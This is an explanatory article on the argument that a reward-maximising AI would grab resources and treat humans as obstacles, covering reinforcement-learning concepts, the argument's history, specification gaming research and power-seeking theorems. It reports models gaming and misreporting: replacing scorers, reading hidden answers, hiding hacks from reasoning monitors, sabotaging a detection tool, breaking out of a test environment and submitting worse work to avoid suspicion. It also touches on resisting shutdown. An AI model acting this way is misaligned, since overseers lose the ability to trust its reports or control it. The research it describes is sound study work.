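# Would a reward-maximising AI use up all available matter and treat humans as an obstacle?

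## What a reward-maximising AI is and what the argument claims

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. One of its older arguments is about a machine with a fixed objective, a quantity that it tries to increase whatever else happens. According to this argument, a capable enough machine of this kind would try to control all the matter and energy it could reach, because it could always find further use for them. It would also treat people as rivals for those resources and as a danger to its plans.

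In one version the objective is the machine's own reward, the number that a reinforcement learning system receives as a measure of how well it is doing. Three computer scientists, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), gave this version its fullest published defence in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with the process that supplies its reward. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter then wrote for a general audience in The Conversation that humanity would probably not survive if anyone deployed such an agent.

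### Agents, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, software learns what to do from scores instead of step-by-step instructions. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the 2022 paper, compares the software to a dog working out which actions lead to a treat. Cohen and Hutter trace the underlying problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how a doctor should assign two untested treatments to a line of patients to cure the most people. Each choice of treatment is an action and each cure is a reward. The problem is difficult because the doctor has to learn how actions affect rewards while already treating patients.

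A smaller example, a program that runs a greenhouse heater, is enough to explain the vocabulary. Every hour the program reads a thermometer and switches the heater on or off. A circuit attached to the thermometer then sends the program a 1 if the reading is between 18 and 24 degrees, and a 0 otherwise.

The program is the *agent*, the thing that observes and acts. The 1 or 0 is the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action: "heat whenever the reading is below 20" is a policy, and so is "never heat". The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come, often with later rewards counted for less. The *discount factor*, written γ, is the number between 0 and 1 that does this scaling down, once for every step of delay. If r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it and so on, the expected discounted return of a policy π is

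V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + … ], when the agent follows π.

The E stands for "expected value", the average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The discount factor, γ, in effect sets how far ahead the agent looks. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives a hundred hours after the next one counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of its full value. With γ at 0.99 it counts for a little over a third, and at 0.999 for about nine tenths.

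Designers often divide training into *episodes*, which are stretches of actions that share one score. An episode could be a single night in the greenhouse, with the successful hours counted at dawn. For a language model trained this way, an episode is often one attempt at a problem, with one reward at the end.

At the start, the agent does not know what its actions do. It learns a *world model*, an account of how its actions affect its observations and reward. The greenhouse agent might learn that an hour of heating adds two degrees, that nights are colder than days, and that a reading of 21 earns a reward of 1. With a good enough world model, it can predict the results of a policy without trying it.

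The remaining term, "maximising", is stronger than it may look. In the sense the argument needs, it means comparing all the available policies by their expected return and choosing the one with the highest. A maximiser therefore rejects a policy with a good expected return if another policy's is even slightly higher.

Suppose the heater has a 1% chance of failing in any hour, and that once it fails the greenhouse stays cold for good. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for every hour of warmth, the expected return is about 50, compared with 100 for a heater that never failed. Now suppose the agent can fit a second heater, which means forgoing the first two hours of reward but cuts the hourly risk of losing all heat to 0.1%. This raises the expected return to about 89, so a maximiser fits the second heater even though nobody told it to value spare heaters. The choice depends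 on the discount factor. With γ at 0.5, the expected return is about 2 without the second heater and about 0.5 with it, so the agent doesn't fit one.

A *reward-maximiser* is an idealised agent that always picks the actions it expects to bring the highest return. Engineers use reward to adjust a program during training, but this alone does not show that the trained program itself aims for a high return.

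### Two kinds of fixed objective

The best-known illustration of the argument is about paperclips rather than reward. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence (which he defined as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and would turn first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He thought this could happen if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing the goal.

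The paperclip machine's objective is a state of the world. Only actual paperclips count towards it, so a forged inventory would not help. A reward-maximiser's objective is the number that arrives at its input. In the greenhouse, somebody could raise that number without warming the plants by holding a candle under the thermometer. The reading would go up and the circuit would send a 1 while the tomatoes froze. This would achieve the reward-maximiser's objective, but it would do nothing for an agent whose objective was warm plants.

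The AI researcher Steve Omohundro drew this distinction in a March 2008 talk, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He gave the example of a chess robot with an internal register that records how many games it has won. If its designers tell it to make that register as large as possible, it may find a subprogram that increments the register without playing chess. Omohundro compared this to the laboratory rats that went without food to keep pressing a lever wired to their pleasure centres, which is where the term "wireheading" comes from. He proposed writing the goal in terms of what one wants to happen in the world.

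Given this distinction, to "convert matter into reward" can only mean to use matter as equipment for getting reward. Reward is a number, so an agent can't make it out of steel the way a paperclip machine makes paperclips. The greenhouse agent could use steel for a third heater or a wall around the thermometer, fuel as a reserve for a hard winter, and computer chips to better forecast what might break. Each of these makes it more likely that the next number is a 1, and the number after that. If the reward had no upper limit, the agent could also use matter to make the numbers larger.

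Cohen and Hutter give the example of an agent that sees its reward, a number between 0 and 1, through a camera. The agent never stops trying to raise the probability that the camera will record a 1 forever. It can always put more energy into guarding the camera against threats, which they say include asteroids, cosmic rays and humans who interfere.

### Where the idea came from

Writers usually credit the first version to Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI Laboratory at MIT. In the form that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Minsky suggested that a program designed to settle the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the resources of Earth to build more powerful supercomputers. (The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, stood open until an AI-assisted proof in November 2026.)

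The attribution to Minsky is plausible, but few written sources support it. In his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) warned that programs that make themselves more and more powerful could put their goals ahead of ours after only "the slightest accident of careless design". But the epilogue doesn't mention the Riemann hypothesis or a machine that consumes the planet. Eric Drexler, whose doctorate Minsky supervised, later recalled a conversation from around 1990 in which Minsky said that a machine trying to play perfect chess might, as a subgoal, convert the resources of the universe into computers. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes Minsky only as a possible origin.

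The earliest full written statement of the argument seems to be Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). It describes an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis and turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, "exterminating humanity along the way". More generally, Yudkowsky argued that converting the whole solar system is a useful step towards any goal that more computing or physical power can serve better. Even a tiny gain is enough, he added, if nothing in the machine's goals gives weight to how things are now arranged. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) named him as a leader in warning of this sort of danger, with the example of a chess machine that takes apart our infrastructure and our bodies to enlarge its circuits.

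Yudkowsky was not especially alarmed in 2001. He thought it would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" to give an AI the Riemann hypothesis as its only top-level goal, and he expected a well-designed system to notice that destroying the solar system was unwelcome. His best-known sentence on the subject is from *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he circulated in draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) and published in 2008. He wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

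By then the claim about resources was becoming more general. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings the following February, that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. One is the drive to acquire resources, which he listed in the talk as space, time, free energy and matter. He also said there that such a system has no built-in concern for whoever gets hurt in the process.

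In 2008 the two halves of the later argument were still separate. A machine that sought resources was seen as dangerous, while one that tampered with its own reward register seemed perhaps useless to its owners but hardly a threat to anyone else. Daniel Dewey, then a researcher in the same small field, connected the two. An agent that has tampered with its reward in this way, known as a wireheaded agent, still has something to lose, and Dewey argued that it might go on acquiring energy, space and time to make sure that nobody could stop it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the combined idea to a wide readership. He argued for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals share instrumental goals such as survival and acquiring resources. He also coined the phrase "infrastructure profusion" for an AI turning much of the reachable universe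 into equipment for its goal, and one of his examples was an AI that cared only about its reward signal.

In 2022 Cohen and colleagues offered an account of why an agent would come to pursue the reward signal. Earlier writers had mostly supposed that the designers chose a bad goal or told the machine to maximise the value in a register. Cohen and colleagues considered an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from observation, and argued that it can never separate the reward signal from what the signal refers to. When people send a large reward to show that they like how the world is going, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. In the Oxford summary Cohen also emphasises inference, saying that if humans can think of several ways rewards might depend on actions, a very advanced agent can be expected to think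 of them too.

### The argument in five premises

Different authors divide the argument differently (Cohen and colleagues work from six assumptions). The following statement has five premises, each with a short name.

1. **Agency.** The system plans far ahead, and picks its actions so as to maximise the expected value of one quantity.
2. **Signal.** That quantity is the reward signal the system receives, and not the state of the world that its designers meant the reward to report.
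3. **Resources.** More matter and energy always help. Whatever the system already controls, a further amount would raise the expected value of the quantity, if only slightly.
4. **Conflict.** Humans are in the way. They may switch the system off or take back control of its reward, and they need resources that it could use.
5. **Capability.** The system can win. If it sets out to take control of its reward and of the resources around it, people cannot stop it.

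According to the argument, such a system would seize control of its reward, use all the matter and energy it could get to keep that control, and leave people without what they need to live. Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would compete with us for every usable joule on Earth and leave none for us.

The conclusion describes what a system would do if all five premises were true of it. It doesn't address whether anyone will build such a system. The argument also doesn't require the AI to hate humans or revolt against them. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, described this as indifference rather than malice, since human survival takes scarce resources and an AI may have other uses for them.

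The first premise uses the word "maximise", and a maximiser takes any improvement, however small. This is why the third premise can include the words "if only slightly". The fifth premise requires that the AI could win a struggle with people without putting more reward at risk than it could secure. Otherwise, a maximiser would leave them alone.

For an objective like Bostrom's paperclips, the signal premise is unnecessary. The quantity in the first premise is then the number of paperclips, and the other premises are unchanged. Showing that AI systems do not pursue their reward signal therefore answers the reward version of the argument but not the paperclip version.

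The signal premise is why Cohen and Hutter deny that choosing a better goal would solve the problem for reward, as one could argue it would in the paperclip story. On their account, the trouble does not come from foolish or wicked operators giving the wrong rewards at the wrong times. Even if the greenhouse designers picked exactly the right range of temperatures, an agent that fits this premise would still regard warm plants as one of several ways to get a 1.

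## Specification gaming: scoring well without doing the task

The signal premise depends on a gap between the reward and what the designers meant it to measure. Trained systems already exploit such gaps, a behaviour researchers call *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines it as taking an action that the developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on the function that evaluates the system.

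Both conditions can hold in the greenhouse without anyone tampering with the equipment. Suppose the thermometer hangs beside the heater. The agent could keep that corner at 21 degrees all winter while the tomatoes at the far end froze. Every reading would be accurate, the circuit would work as designed, and the agent would receive a reward of 1 every hour.

In *reward tampering*, the agent interferes with the process that produces or delivers the reward. The candle trick would count if the agent did it itself, and so would rewiring the circuit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats tampering as a special case of reward hacking. It calls the border between tampering and other gaming imprecise, because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering like any other unwanted act if it could detect the effects.

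An honest mistake normally lowers the agent's reward. If its world model wrongly predicts a mild night and it leaves the heater off, the tomatoes freeze and the circuit sends a 0. Real cases can be harder to classify as mistakes or gaming. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, found one such case while preparing *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). One of its tasks allowed only a small set of programming operations, but models often used forbidden ones and scored very well. METR left the task out of its count because it could not tell whether the models were exploiting a weak scorer or had lost track of the rule.

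A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. In one experiment, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. It learned to run to the right, and when the experimenters moved the coin, it still ran right without collecting it. The agent was not exploiting a flaw in the reward function, since running past the coin earned nothing. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, makes the same distinction in *Reward Function Design*. In specification gaming, the reward function itself scores unwanted behaviour highly, while in goal misgeneralisation, the agent's learned values depart from the reward function in unfamiliar situations.

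### A proxy that rises while the true objective falls

A *proxy* is a measure that stands in for what somebody actually wants. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in terms of a proxy reward and a true reward. They call the two *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected return. A switch from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true return. If no such policies exist, the two reward functions are *unhackable*.

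Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, so the true return is the number of clean rooms. The table compares two plans under two possible proxies.

| Rooms cleaned | True return | Proxy that rewards only the attic | Proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |

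The attic-only proxy ranks the plans in the wrong order, so it is hackable. The plans tie under the proxy that also rewards the bedroom, and no other choice of rooms reverses the owner's ranking, so this proxy is unhackable even though it gives no points for the kitchen. The result depends on how much the owner values each room. If the attic were worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, a proxy that gave 1 point for every room would be hackable, because it would rank the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, by 2 to 1, while the owner would prefer the kitchen, by 3 to 2.5.

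A hackable proxy need not cause harm. With unlimited time, a robot rewarded only for cleaning the attic could clean the whole house without losing any reward. The proxy can cause harm when the robot has to choose which rooms to clean. If the attic takes as long as the other two rooms together, and the battery lasts for only one of these jobs, a robot that maximises the proxy will clean the attic every day and never clean the kitchen.

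Skalse and colleagues proved that hackability is almost unavoidable once policies can choose their actions partly at random. Across all such policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Roughly, this is because a policy's expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy earns them, so both returns are linear functions of the same frequencies. Unless both returns increase in exactly the same direction or one is constant, some small change to the frequencies raises one and lowers the other, and random policies can make small changes in any direction.

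The theorem is less alarming for a finite list of policies, such as the robot's eight possible choices of rooms, because unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward then always exist. The theorem also covers changes of policy that training might never find. Skalse and colleagues wrote that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) thought the definition too restrictive and proposed another in *Correlated Proxies*. They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before further training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. For example, a cleaning robot's proxy is hackable only if maximising it leaves the house dirtier than the reference policy would.

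Early success is poor evidence that a proxy is safe. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the proxy and true returns rose together at first, then the true return suddenly collapsed while the proxy return kept rising. They also cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

### From game agents to language models

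The standard early example is a boat-racing agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described at OpenAI in 2016. It went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. In 2020, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published a long list of similar cases. Other examples include a robot that placed itself between the camera and an object so that it seemed to have grasped the object, and an evolved circuit that was meant to generate its own signal but picked up radio signals from nearby computers. These cases are now mainly of historical interest. As METR points out, the boat agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to work, so it could not have known it was doing anything wrong.

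Language models do have such knowledge, and they still game their tasks. METR's 2025 report concentrates on OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. METR asked o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. Its code searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled the step the scorer needed to time it properly. In a programming-contest task, o3 replaced the scorer with a dummy that always reported success and submitted a trivial program.

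METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggested that the RE-Bench scorers were easier for o3 to bypass because it could read them in full, although those tasks may also be harder. METR thought it had probably missed some cases, because each of its two detection methods caught some that the other did not.

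Ignorance of what users wanted does not explain most of this. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered yes. METR also added various instructions to the prompt of one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect. When the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of the 20 runs, though METR conceded that the scenario may have looked contrived. METR knew of only one case in which its human testers, whom it paid more for higher scores, had done anything similar.

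A year later, cheating had become frequent enough to make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. In some runs the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR was estimating the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes on half its attempts. According to R&D World, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, so it is unlikely to exaggerate the cheating.

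### What makes models game more or less

METR built its tasks to measure ability, and they reveal little about the causes of gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues designed eight settings to study those causes, and five of the settings involve no coding. In one, a model works in customer service and is supposed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. If it omits the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones, the difference counts as gaming. In another, the model has a sales quota that it can reach only by recording invalid sales. In a data-entry setting, the model is supposed to summarise several articles, one of which is missing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format, and made up a summary.

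Every frontier model tested gamed its tasks at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest rate, and the two Claude models had the lowest. To find out whether reinforcement learning was responsible, the researchers compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the harder tasks to have any chance of gaming them.

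The same study found that instructions forbidding the specific exploit, or letting the model give up on an impossible task, reduced gaming substantially, though not to zero. METR's requests to o3 were more general, which might explain why they had so little effect.

High rates of cheating are not inevitable. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, published results for 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported rates from the same tests of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The models all date from the same period, so the gap suggests that developers' choices have a large effect on how often models cheat.

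A low rate of cheating could also mean that a model recognises tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) took a task with a tempting shortcut and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. In some runs that looked honest at first, Fable 5.2 had described its solution with numbers that did not match its own code. The work took a couple of days and peralice called it very tentative, but it is a reason not to treat a rate near zero as proof that the tendency has gone.

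### Penalising the evidence

Penalising gaming during training can teach a model to hide it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI reasoning model that, during training on coding tasks, discovered tricks that worked almost everywhere, such as ending the program before any tests could run. The model often stated its plan in its written reasoning. A weaker model monitoring that reasoning caught 95% of the hacks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the actions. Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model kept hacking but stopped mentioning the hacks in its reasoning, and the monitor could no longer detect most of them.

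Google has since seen the same effect by accident, in a small training run outside any production model. A penalty meant for shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. They also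 reported that Gemini 4 Argon itself had tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

In both companies' runs, the developers wanted less gaming but penalised only gaming that a monitor could detect, so the penalty was itself a proxy.

### Whether gaming grows into tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) made the first well-known attempt to find out whether gaming tests leads a model to take the much larger step of seizing control of its reward. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in progressively worse ways, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. They then gave it access to a mock-up of its own training code, including the part that computed its reward. None of the earlier tasks had involved anything like this.

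The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A comparison model that had not been through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials. Gaming did generalise to tampering, but very rarely, and after training that Denison and colleagues had designed to encourage it.

Tampering with scorers has since become much easier to find. In METR's programming contest, o3 replaced the scorer, even though nobody had deliberately led it to do so through a series of smaller offences. But the contest was a test, so the tampering had no effect on o3's training.

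In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which gives evidence that learning to game tasks can lead a model to misbehave in quite different ways. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from the company's own training, chosen because a model could cheat on them. At about the point where the model learned to cheat, it also began to do worse on tests of other misconduct that the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about how to hide its goals. When they asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of runs.

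When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misconduct did not appear. The other misconduct therefore seems to have depended on whether the model learned to cheat as something permitted or as something forbidden. InternetUA mentions another Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat in training again went on to more serious misbehaviour.

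Incidents have also occurred outside experiments of this kind. According to InternetUA, in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. After gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, the model submitted a deliberately worse solution, on the grounds that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

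### Which premises this evidence supports

There is strong evidence that stated and intended objectives diverge under optimisation. It covers many developers and kinds of task, and the comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning suggests that training is a cause. The argument depends on this claim, but the claim is weaker than any of the five premises.

Specification gaming gives the signal premise some support. A model that replaces its scorer may be pursuing reward, but it may equally want the tests to pass, or be repeating a move that earned reward in training without aiming at anything beyond the task. METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations, and takes the cheating there as a sign of what they learned in training. That interpretation fits all three explanations. Telling them apart takes a different kind of test, such as the one in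 which Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards.

The support for the agency premise is weak. The Hugging Face break-in and the deliberately imperfect solution both took planning, and the second involved giving up some score to avoid suspicion. But each plan was for completing a single task, so neither shows a system that looks far ahead to maximise one quantity.

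These cases give a little support to both the conflict and capability premises. The sabotaged detection tool suggests that training can lead a model to act against the people who check its work, but not that the model competes with them for resources. Models have also shown some of the capability the argument requires. They found loopholes in tests that METR had tried to make robust to cheating, and in the Hugging Face case they got through a real company's defences. Defeating people who are trying to stop them would take far more capability than this.

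None of this evidence supports the resources premise. Most of the exploits that METR describes saved effort, and many of the tasks had a maximum score of 1. Once o3's dummy scorer had given it full marks, more computing power could not have raised its score. Unlike a system that only cheats on a test, an agent of the kind that Cohen and colleagues describe would go on to guard its score against every conceivable threat. A flawed reward alone also doesn't imply that a system would seek power. Skalse and colleagues noted in 2022 that some writers expect power-seeking to make even slight errors in a reward potentially catastrophic, but that nobody had yet rigorously established this.

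## Why almost any fixed objective is said to favour gaining resources

The claim that almost any fixed objective favours gaining resources rests mainly on theory. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a capable agent will seek matter and energy whatever its final goal, because they serve so many purposes. The argument for catastrophe depends on a stronger version of this thesis than the one usually stated.

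Besides the drive to acquire resources, Omohundro listed drives to use them efficiently, self-improve, decide rationally, avoid being harmed, protect the system's goal from modification, and protect its measure of success from corruption. His opening example was a chess-playing robot. He wrote that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself, and "try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety".

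Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard wording. Some instrumental values are convergent, he wrote, because attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, "implying" that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He named five:

- **Self-preservation.** An agent that still exists later can do more for its goal.
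- **Goal-content integrity.** An agent that keeps its present goal is more likely to go on acting for it.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- **Technological perfection.** Better methods get more of what the agent values out of the same inputs.
- **Resource acquisition.** Matter, energy, space and time are the inputs.

Bostrom attached exceptions to most of these. An agent might change its own goal so that partners could trust it to keep a bargain. It might prefer less intelligence if thinking uses too many resources, like the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain once it has settled on a rock. It might not expand if its technology would make expansion use too many resources, or if rivals have already taken everything within reach. He also thought "drive" was a misleading word, because filing a tax return helps people with most of their goals,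 yet nobody has a drive to do it.

He still concluded that an agent that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats. It might cooperate with people as long as that produced the most digits, but it would destroy humanity if it came to expect more digits from doing so.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The word "implying" in Bostrom's definition joins two claims, but one can be true without the other. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates them and adds a third, which he thinks the catastrophe argument needs. In the greenhouse example, the first claim is that a spare heater would help the agent keep getting its reward. The second is that the agent will try to get one. The third is that it will keep acquiring heaters, fuel and steel until the town has none left.

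The first claim, the weak form of the thesis, is hard to deny, but it doesn't imply the second. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that although a billion dollars would help him with many of his goals, he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take. What an agent pursues depends on what it would have to give up, the odds of success and the alternatives, as well as on what would be useful to have.

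The third claim, the strong form, is that many kinds of intelligent agent would pursue power or resources so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad compares this to robbing a bank. He could use the money, but he wouldn't rob one even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Defenders of the strong form have to show both that AI systems would find resources useful and that nothing else they care about would hold them back.

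### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), is the best-known attempt to formalise the thesis mathematically. Some critics had suggested that worries about power-hungry machines merely project human instincts onto software. Turner and colleagues investigated whether seeking power could be the best policy for an agent without those instincts.

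Turner and colleagues used a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. Researchers usually ask which policy is best for a given reward function. Turner and colleagues instead kept the environment fixed, varied the reward function, and asked which actions are best for most reward functions.

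A small example shows the main idea. An agent at a fork can go left to end state A, or go right and choose between end states B, C and D. Once it enters an end state, it stays there for good. Suppose the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, so all that matters is where it ends up. Suppose also that the rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, each is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are to the right, so going right is optimal three times in four.

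One objection to this calculation is that it draws the rewards at random, and nobody chooses an AI's reward that way. Turner and colleagues therefore defined "most" by starting with any reward function and counting the ways to shuffle its rewards among the states. For example, an agent goes left if A, B, C and D have the rewards 10, 1, 2 and 3. These four numbers can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The agent goes left in the 6 that give A the 10, and right in the 18 that give it to B, C or D.

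At least as many arrangements of the rewards make right better as make left better. Whenever A has the highest reward, left is better, and swapping the rewards of A and B makes right better. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so each arrangement that makes left better can be paired with its own arrangement that makes right better. Turner and colleagues extended this result to any environment in which one option contains a copy of everything another option offers, once the states are relabelled. If the copy covers whole futures, meaning which states the agent visits and how often, the result holds for every discount factor. If it covers only the places where the agent could settle permanently, the result holds for agents that maximise average reward.

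The same argument applies to shutdown, which models of a task often represent as a state the agent can never leave, like death in a game. A. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man at a moment when going left means immediate death and going in other directions keeps thousands of possible outcomes open. They keep the game's rules but drop its scoring. For most reward functions, including ones unrelated to eating dots, an agent that maximises average reward avoids dying there. If the small case had a thousand end states on the right instead of three, random rewards would favour going right 1,000 times in 1,001.

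The same counting argument applies to any single state in which an agent might stay forever. A robot also tends not to settle permanently in the exact centre of a room, because there are so many other spots. But it may pass through the centre on its way somewhere else, whereas it can't go on to another state after shutdown.

*What "power" means.* Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

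POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here V*(s) is the highest expected return the agent can get starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't control it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into an average per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power of A is 1/2, the average of one draw, and the power of the junction is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. The junction's power equals the probability that right is optimal only because the rewards are spread evenly. Another distribution would usually change the power but leave the probability at 3/4.

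Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so even an agent with nobody to control could have a great deal of it. Gallow remarks that if power just means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then of course it is useful. But the formal definition does not guarantee that gaining power is optimal. Turner and colleagues constructed an environment in which the action that leads to more power (3/4, compared with 2/3) is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

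Their theorems apply to agents that act optimally and can observe the whole state of their environment. A definition based on optimal policies counts picking the winning lottery ticket as an ability, although nobody knows which ticket to pick. They proposed an alternative measure for limited agents, which rises as the agent learns more. A later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramar extended it to agents that have learned a goal in training. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, notes that the 2023 result is a proof, not an experiment, and that it assumes the agent has acquired some goal consistent with its training.

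Matter and energy do not appear in any of these theorems. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when the discount factor is close to 1, but they did not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" power-seeking policies disempower others.

### Whether these arguments reach the strong claim

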